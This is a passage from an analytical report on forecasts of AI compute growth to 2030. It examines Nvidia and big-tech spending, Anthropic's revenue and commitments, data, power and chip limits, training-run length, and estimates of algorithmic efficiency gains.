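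Events since then support the estimated construction times more than the claim that investors will wait. Epoch AI now finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, near the bottom of the range in the table. But OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. That would be a threefold increase, well above the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho used as their starting point. Developers have also signed multi-year contracts, committing money long before they can know the returns.

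### Nvidia's revenue as a test

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, used revenue to estimate when AI could do all the work that people can do remotely. Jobs that people can do from home account for about $7.4 trillion a year in US wages. Erdil scaled this up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere, and got roughly $20 trillion. Erdil then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level.

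The estimate depended almost entirely on the assumed shape of revenue growth. Exponential growth gave seven to eight years. But Nvidia's revenue had grown nearly linearly since early 2023, with each quarter's annualised figure about $20 billion higher than the last, and extending that trend gave a date centuries away. Erdil thought a path between the two was most plausible, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. The median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance within ten.

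The history of internet companies gave some support for expecting a slowdown. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Nvidia's revenue has since risen far above the linear trend. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. The linear trend would have taken it to about $77 billion. Annualised revenue rose by $78 billion in the latest quarter, almost four times the increase that Erdil extrapolated. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the following quarter.

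Repeating Erdil's calculation with the new figures changes the three dates by very different amounts:

- **Exponential:** At the past year's growth rate, revenue reaches $20 trillion in early 2032. The original calculation gave 2032 or 2033.
- **Linear:** At the latest quarter's pace, it takes about 60 years instead of centuries.
- **Intermediate:** If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, starting from the past year's rate, revenue reaches the threshold in the early 2040s.

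The November figures therefore undermine the straight line as a description of the recent trend, but not the expectation of an eventual slowdown. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia itself forecasts growth of about 75% in its next financial year, down from 103% over the past year. With price-performance growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, customers would buy 2.6 times as much compute from Nvidia as in the year before.

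Erdil's method also has a weakness that matters more after the recent surge. Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending on chips, much of which is an investment in expected demand, so it can rise quickly even if AI has not yet replaced much paid work. The revenue of AI developers is closer to what Erdil wanted to measure, although in 2025 quarterly figures were public for Nvidia but not for the developers.

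### Spending and revenue in late 2026

The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, have so far kept to the 70% trend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. That is also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Their guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion. At the midpoint, their spending would have grown by about 71% a year since 2024.

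For 2027, the four companies have indicated only the direction of their spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. That would be a record and would buy about twice as much compute as in 2026. But it would be only 37% above the 2026 guidance, which is slower growth than the 70% trend. Staying on that trend would take about $1.24 trillion.

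Totals also depend on what analysts count. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites data company FactSet's July estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026, which includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. Epoch AI's $1 trillion for 2027 covers AI capex across the whole industry. Comparing one source's total for 2026 with another's for 2027 could falsely suggest a slowdown or hide one.

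Demand for computing is strong. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48%. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's finance chief saying that demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so a cut in capital spending does not necessarily mean that a company has lost confidence in AI.

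Paying for the expansion has become harder. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capex, at $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, though a fine and a build-up of inventory also contributed at Google. An extra $270 billion of capex in 2027 would be more than four times that $62 billion, and the companies would need much higher earnings or more outside money to cover it.

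Anthropic has published the most detailed recent figures of any AI developer because it is preparing to go public. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.95 billion, more than 12 times that of a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of text the models process. This is an annual rate of about $68 billion, more than twice the combined annual rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025.

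*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's growth is already slowing. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. The third-quarter rate is about 1.5 times the May rate. If that were a typical three-month increase, revenue would still be growing about fivefold a year, far more than the 2.7-fold growth needed to support a quadrupling of compute. Some of one company's sales may come at its competitors' expense, so Anthropic's growth can't be used as a measure of the industry's.

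Anthropic also appears to be earning more from each chip. Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and that this had not increased since ChatGPT's release. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was consistent with that figure. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rate had grown about 7.5-fold, while Epoch AI's estimates implied only about a fourfold increase in its compute over the whole year. If newer models keep earning more per chip, revenue can pay for faster growth in compute than Erdil expected.

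Revenue on that scale has not yet produced steady profits. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion of compute payments. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has $924 billion of purchase commitments.

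The figures in this section differ in how much they can establish about the future:

| Figure | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest spenders' capex, third quarter of 2026 | Over $210 billion | Observed |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Observed |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.95 billion | Observed, unaudited |
| Chip price-performance since 2023 | 1.49× a year | Observed, estimated by Epoch AI |
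| Anthropic's spending commitments | $895.4 billion | Observed contracts for future payments |
| Four largest spenders' capex, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company plans, over two-thirds already spent |
| OpenAI's spending on compute in 2026 | $50 billion | Company plan |
| Nvidia's revenue growth in its next financial year | About 75% | Company expectation |
| AI capex in 2027 | $1 trillion | Assumed |
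| Chip price-performance to 2030 | 1.49× a year | Assumed |
| Growth in the leading developers' compute to 2030 | 4× a year | Assumed |

Price-performance appears twice because the figure observed for the past is also assumed for the future. Contracts are harder to classify. They are stronger evidence than a statement of intent, but a developer can honour them only if its revenue or funding grows, and the parties can renegotiate if it does not.

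### Circular reasoning and circular financing

The case for continued investment is circular, as *AI in 2030* openly sets out. If investment keeps growing, compute can keep growing. More compute makes AI more capable, and more capable AI earns more revenue. The prospect of that revenue is the reason to expect investment to keep growing.

This describes a feedback loop, and real businesses often grow this way. Anthropic's results suggest that the loop was working in 2026, since better models brought in revenue that helped pay for more compute. But forecasters err when they treat the steps as separate evidence. A capability forecast that assumes continued investment cannot also be independent support for the claim that investment will continue. If better models stopped bringing in enough new revenue, both predictions would fail.

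Economic models that extend the loop to full automation produce extreme results. *AI in 2030* cites a simplified model in which a large enough training run can automate all work. In that model, the optimal level of AI investment soon reaches double-digit percentages of world output, the same range as $19 trillion. Edelman and Ho mention a related result, which they consider dubious, that it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion immediately. Such models show that very high spending could be rational if investors were sure that AI would automate all work, but they are not evidence that investors are sure.

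The financing can also be circular, as when a supplier invests in a customer that then uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Both companies report growth, but the sale is weaker evidence of demand from outside the AI industry. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that the rapid expansion of this financing has linked parts of the financial system more closely, making trouble in one more likely to spread to others.

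Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. The Bank also estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. Some of these commitments are guarantees or leases that support separate companies set up to own data centres, which makes it harder for lenders to judge what the cloud companies might eventually owe. The Bank expects AI businesses to need more financing in 2027 than in 2026.

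The Bank credits AI investment with supporting global growth and does not predict a crash. It warns that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. The feedback loop would then reverse, because less money would buy less compute, slower progress would bring in less revenue, and investors would have further reason to hold back.

Investors have already reacted sharply to smaller disappointments. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, partly because its search business was growing more slowly. In November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week, then recovered some of it. Neither fall has yet led the large companies to announce lower spending for 2027.

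A loss of investor confidence would take time to affect compute. Large data centres take about two years to build, so many of those due to open in 2028 are already under construction or under contract. Companies could still delay buying the chips to fill them. Even so, projections for the early 2030s depend much more on continued growth in investment than projections for 2027 do.

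## Assumptions about data, power and chips

Money buys more AI progress only if developers can find data to train on, electricity to run their chips and factories to make them. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each supply could support by the end of the decade:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
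| Electricity at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| AI chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit exists because a model's layers have to work in sequence and chips have to exchange results, which limits how many training steps fit into a run. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Even the narrowest range in the table spans a factor of about 30, mostly because of assumptions about growth and sharing.

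### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised) estimates the stock of public text from the size of Google's index. The index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each and about four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has about 130 trillion. The whole web, including social media and private messages, has about 3,100 trillion.

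Much of this text is too poor to be useful. The researchers estimate that developers can train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without significantly harming performance. On the other hand, a model can read the same text several times, which they treat as worth up to five times as much text. Combining these choices gives very different totals, in trillions of tokens:

| Text counted | Everything | 10% kept, read once | 40% kept, repetition worth 5× |
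|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 13 | 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 51 | 1,020 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 310 | 6,200 |

Two people who accept all the same measurements could still publish adjusted figures for the available training data that differ by a factor of almost 500. The lowest figure is probably too low, since the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues use about 400 trillion tokens for their main projection.

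The projected date when training text runs out depends only weakly on the estimated size of the stock. Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, so a stock ten times larger would last only about 2.6 years longer. Villalobos and colleagues project that a single training run will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. If developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, this happens about a year earlier. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI measured faster dataset growth, 2.7-fold a year, and thought public text could run out before 2027. New writing delays the date only slightly, because web text grows roughly linearly, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out, while training compute grows exponentially.

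How much models gain from repeated training data is disputed. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, after which the gains fell quickly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), small models trained on 200 million tokens eventually got worse with more passes. Both results come from datasets far smaller than those used to train leading models. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, suspected that very large datasets can usefully be repeated fewer times because they already contain many explanations of the same facts.

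### Why sparse models need more text

Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. They reach a given performance with less compute, but they need more text for each active parameter. If r is the best number of tokens per active parameter, the formula for training compute gives:

tokens needed = √(r × training compute ÷ 6)

*Slowdown After 2028* applies this to a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a size it expected to be possible in 2026. The table adds the two figures for dense models, which use all their parameters:

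| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2022 estimate | 20 | 115 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3 estimate | 40 | 163 trillion |
| Sparse, one in 8 parameters active | 120 | 283 trillion |
| Sparse, one in 32 active | 240 | 400 trillion |

The sparsest model would use the entire effective stock. It needs about 3.5 times as much text as the 2022 estimate, so text would run out about a year and a half earlier.

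This argument depends on large extrapolations. The Llama 3 estimate comes from a training run about a hundredth the size of the one in question, and the adjustment for sparsity comes from one paper. Developers short of text could also choose a less sparse model and give up some of the savings in compute.

### Replacing human text

Developers can also train on images and video, but researchers disagree about how much text this data is equivalent to. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online. At its central guess of 22 tokens per image or second of video, this data would add 440 trillion tokens. At 1,024 tokens, which one existing model used per image, it would add about 20,000 trillion. Neither conversion measures how much a model learns about language or reasoning from video.

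A larger potential source is synthetic data, which AI models generate. Models can already produce plenty of text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But when models train repeatedly on their own output, that output can become repetitive and unrealistic, so developers need some way to select good examples.

Selecting good synthetic data is easiest when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. A model attempts many problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems for this stage, from which it generated trillions of tokens. The scarce inputs are then good problems and compute. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that generating a synthetic dataset would take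 about as much compute as training on it. Doubling the compute needed for a run in this way would delay a trend of fivefold annual growth in training compute by about five months.

A projection that relies on synthetic data assumes that the skills models learn on checkable tasks will carry over to other work, rather than that the supply of text will last. Villalobos and colleagues considered this unclear, and *Slowdown After 2028* gave a reason for doubt. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the benchmark. This suggests that the training made models more reliable at finding good answers they could already produce, without adding new abilities.

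Supporters of synthetic data reply that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at games by learning only from its own play. They add that judging a research paper or a story is often easier than writing one, so AI judges could extend the method to tasks without automatic tests.

Models now complete week-long software tasks, so progress on tasks with easily checked results seems unlikely to stop soon, although better initial training may explain part of that progress. METR found that models did much worse at designing AI evaluations, so the dispute about harder-to-check tasks remains open. If data were becoming a limit, larger initial training runs would bring smaller gains, and models would keep improving at mathematics and code but stall at work that requires judgement.

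### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Part of the growth in training compute has come from running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But if a run is long, a competitor can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first.

Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and starts training T years before it. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips' price-performance 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. Starting earlier allows more computation but forgoes these improvements:

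value of the run ∝ T × 4.05^(−T)

The best length for a training run is T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the best length, which would be less than six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year.

Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that leading runs had stabilised at around two months, well short of the limit.

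When training runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute falls to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6-fold, unless another source of growth speeds up. Compute would then double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2, and after four years the largest run would use about 160 times as much compute as at the start, instead of 625 times.

Longer runs account for about a fifth of the exponential growth rate of training compute since 2020 (ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5). Epoch AI's figure is about a third because it covers the period since 2018, over which training time grew faster and training compute more slowly. Losing this source of growth would affect only the compute used in individual runs. A developer's total compute, including what it uses for experiments, doesn't depend on how long each run lasts.

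Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, but they would then need to find more power. The power used by the largest runs has been growing 2.1-fold a year, and making up for the lost factor of 1.4 would raise that to about 2.9-fold.

### Power

The 2024 analysis put the power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 6 GW. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts for a run one five-thousandth of that size. It then assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long:

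27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

Without longer runs, the power requirement is about 17 GW. But chips have improved faster than the analysis assumed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives efficiency gains of roughly 40% a year, which would compound to 7.5-fold over six years. If that figure excludes the switch to 8-bit arithmetic, the requirement falls back to about 9 GW.

Other projections for 2030 are in the same range. *AI in 2030* extends the observed trend to about 10 GW, which only the largest power plants can produce. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, jointly forecast more than 4 GW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. They also expect total US capacity for AI to pass 50 GW by 2030, whereas Anthropic expected the country to need that much by 2028.

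Some analysts think power is already the binding limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years for electricity in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. It adds that the largest cloud companies can't power all the chips they have. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* attributes the shortage to slow grid connections, not a lack of energy. The median wait for a new power plant to connect rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months.

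In December 2025, Epoch AI's researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, as xAI did in Memphis with rented gas generators. They can also afford it, since Epoch AI expected power infrastructure to cost about 40% as much as the chips it supplies. Long waits for a connection are therefore better evidence that the grid is slow than that AI data centres will open late.

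Using construction records, Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. If this trend continued, capacity would reach about 5.2 million by January 2028. The largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, which is three or four months behind the trend, but companies may still announce larger sites.

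Data center plans can also fall behind schedule. OpenAI's Stargate project aims for more than 9 GW by 2029 but had only 0.3 GW operating in April 2026. Missed opening dates and growing stocks of uninstalled chips would suggest that power was limiting developers. Developers could also spread a training run across several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run using about a dozen, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

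### Chips

In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch's median estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Whether that is plausible depends on how quickly the world's stock of chips grows. The chips delivered by the end of 2025 were equivalent to 20 million H100s. If that stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 900 million four years later, and one developer would need a ninth of it. If it grows 1.7-fold a year, it will reach about 170 million, and the same developer would need three fifths of it.

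Supply was still growing fast in late 2026. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Memory remains a large part of the cost. Spending on components for AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to high-bandwidth memory. The rise in memory spending could reflect larger volumes, higher prices or both, so it doesn't prove a shortage.

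Chip factories could become the next bottleneck. In 2024, AI chips needed only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer, so they could still take capacity from phones and other products. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that room to run out around 2028. Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced factory has a lead time of four to five years, so one planned today would add little by 2030.

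A chip shortage would raise rental prices and slow growth in the computing power sold each quarter. Prices did rise in early 2026, and in May Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But the computing power sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year in October, so the evidence so far suggests strong demand rather than stalled production.

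### Feasible and expected

The 2024 analysis covered technical feasibility but not willingness to invest. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI forecasts that the "likeliest outcome is that present trends mostly continue", with the largest models taking about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The 2024 figure is close to this one but can't confirm the forecast, because it is a ceiling on what is feasible and doesn't show whether anyone will pay to reach it.

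A forecast needs both parts:

chance of the run = chance that supplies allow it × chance that someone does it if they can

If the first chance were 80% and the second 50%, the run would have a 40% chance of happening. Reporting only the first number would make the run look twice as likely as it is.

Developers may also have better uses for their chips than a single training run. The 2024 analysis's estimate of distributed power assumed that US data centres would have 30 GW for AI, that the largest company would control 33% of it, and that this company would put 80% of its share into one run, which gives about 8 GW. But Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models take up most of developers' research compute. If the company put only 20% of its share into the run, the run would have about 2 GW, the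 bottom of the original range. The company could still concentrate its chips on one run, so 8 GW may be feasible even if 2 GW is more likely.

The ceilings can also move, because Epoch AI based them largely on expansion that utilities and chipmakers were already planning. It noted that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity with three to five years' notice. A training run that is infeasible under today's plans could therefore become feasible if investors commit early enough.

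## How algorithmic efficiency is measured

Developers who run short of chips or power can still make progress if better methods let them do more with the same compute. Many projections assume that this saving grows about threefold a year. That figure is an estimate, though it can look like an observed trend. Researchers can't count the saving as they count chips, so they estimate how much of AI's improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain.

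People who accept the same benchmark scores can disagree about how fast methods have improved. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of this improvement from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, the lower rate cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 27, and the higher one by a factor of 216,000.

### Compute-equivalent gain

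The standard measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. If the old method needs 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a score that the new one reaches with 10²¹, the gain is five.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function f of compute, such that for every budget C:

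performance of the old method with C = performance of the new method with C ÷ f(C)

A single number such as "fivefold" is the efficiency gain at one compute budget. Most studies assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute on a small training run as on a large one.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 Transformer that matched a 2014 design on an English-to-French translation test with 61 times less compute. Over three years, that averages about a 3.9-fold reduction per year (the cube root of 61), but it describes only one test and one pair of designs.

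### One equation for 231 models

The "three times a year" figure comes from the same paper. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on three standard collections of text. For each model they recorded its loss (how badly it predicts the next token), its number of parameters N, its number of training tokens D and its publication date. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to model size and data, and added a term for time:

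loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the time in years. The values a and b show how much each part of the loss shrinks in a year when model size and data stay the same. Dividing them by α and β converts that improvement into equivalent growth in parameters and data, and adding the two gives the growth rate of "effective compute". With the published values:

0.004 ÷ 0.068 + 0.036 ÷ 0.040 ≈ 0.96 per year

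Since e^0.96 is about 2.6, a year of better methods had the same effect as 2.6 times as much compute. The paper's headline estimate is slightly higher, at 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three. At that rate, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this range as 2 to 6 times a year.

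That range is too narrow because it assumes that the equation has the right form. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-performing equations, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or from 256-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses updated data and gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The central estimate is still threefold.

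Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and note that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also can't separate better algorithms from better training text, since both reduce the compute a model needs.

### Separating methods from compute

Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Suppose capability rises by one point a year while compute grows tenfold. If tenfold compute adds 0.5 points, better methods must add the other 0.5, as much as another tenfold increase in compute would. If tenfold compute adds 0.8 points, methods add only 0.2, as much as a 10^(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or about 1.8-fold, increase would. Both accounts fit the trend equally well, so telling them apart requires models whose compute departs from it, such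 as recent small ones.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Whitfill (2025) adds in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. The equation understates algorithmic progress if developers with better methods also train on more data, because it attributes some of the methods' effect to the data. It overstates progress if good methods let a developer stay ahead with less data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%.

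The exponent for data, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but Ho and colleagues got 0.04. Because the calculation divides by β, a smaller value gives a higher estimated rate. Taken at face value, the mismatch means the estimated rate is about nine times too high, and the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the mismatch may come from the range of compute that their models cover.

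Efficiency also differs greatly between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated a separate effect for each major developer. They found that methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.4-fold a year, but that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, a gap equal to nearly four years of progress at threefold a year.

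The measured trend can depend on which developers are included. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

### Rebuilding the gains by experiment

If methods became 22,000 times as efficient, researchers should be able to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much extra compute it needed without each improvement.

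Changing where the network rescales its internal signals gave the largest gain, 1.87-fold. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain. A better way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05-fold.

These gains also overlap. Multiplying them together with the gain from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold. When the researchers compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM directly, they measured a gain of only 7.9-fold.

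Three other improvements were hard to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from earlier research: twofold for sparse models, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Together these multiply the gain by just under ten, bringing the total to about 76-fold, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

The researchers' explanation is that some inventions save more compute on larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, the curves are:

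LSTM loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style Transformer loss = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain for a Transformer trained with compute C:

gain = (39.7 ÷ 74.9)^(1 ÷ 0.067) × C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute needed to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5× |
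| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130× |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300× |

The gain grows 200-fold across the rows, even though every row compares the same two designs. It also depends on which design's compute is fixed. The gain is 1,300 when an LSTM has to match a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, but only about 220 when a Transformer has to match an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP.

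Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Another 3.7-fold gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text. Influential advice from 2020 favoured larger models, but research in 2022 showed that developers should increase both equally. The Transformer in the table already uses the better division, so its gain includes both changes. Everything else contributed 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

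Because gains multiply, the researchers calculate each share from logarithms. The first two changes together give a 1,309-fold gain, which is 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a log scale (log 1,309 ÷ log 3,360). On this account, most of the measured progress came from two inventions that became more valuable as compute grew, and much less came from a steady series of new ones.

The 88% is a share of the reconstructed gains, which are still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. It also relies on extrapolating far beyond the LSTM experiments. Epoch AI points out that these used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times as large. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes 22,000, so the remaining gap may not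 be real. The two inventions accounted for most of the logarithmic gain across the whole range, so the finding that they dominate is more robust than the total.

The two papers disagree much more about the Transformer than about the total. In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, the Transformer's gain is 6.6-fold for a budget of 10²² FLOP, with an upper limit of 28-fold, compared with 352-fold in the reconstruction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the case against a constant gain conclusive. The experiments are strong evidence that the gain grows with scale among small models. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs as they grow. But nobody has trained an LSTM with close to 10²² FLOP to check whether the pattern continues.

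### How the reference model changes the rate

Suppose developers trained an unchanged 2017-style Transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year. By the formula above, its gain over the LSTM would still grow each year by a factor of 4.1^0.328, or about 1.6, even though the method would be no better than the previous year's Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison with sparse Transformers. The gain over an LSTM grows 63% a year as budgets rise, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. A developer with a fixed budget would see no growth on either measure.

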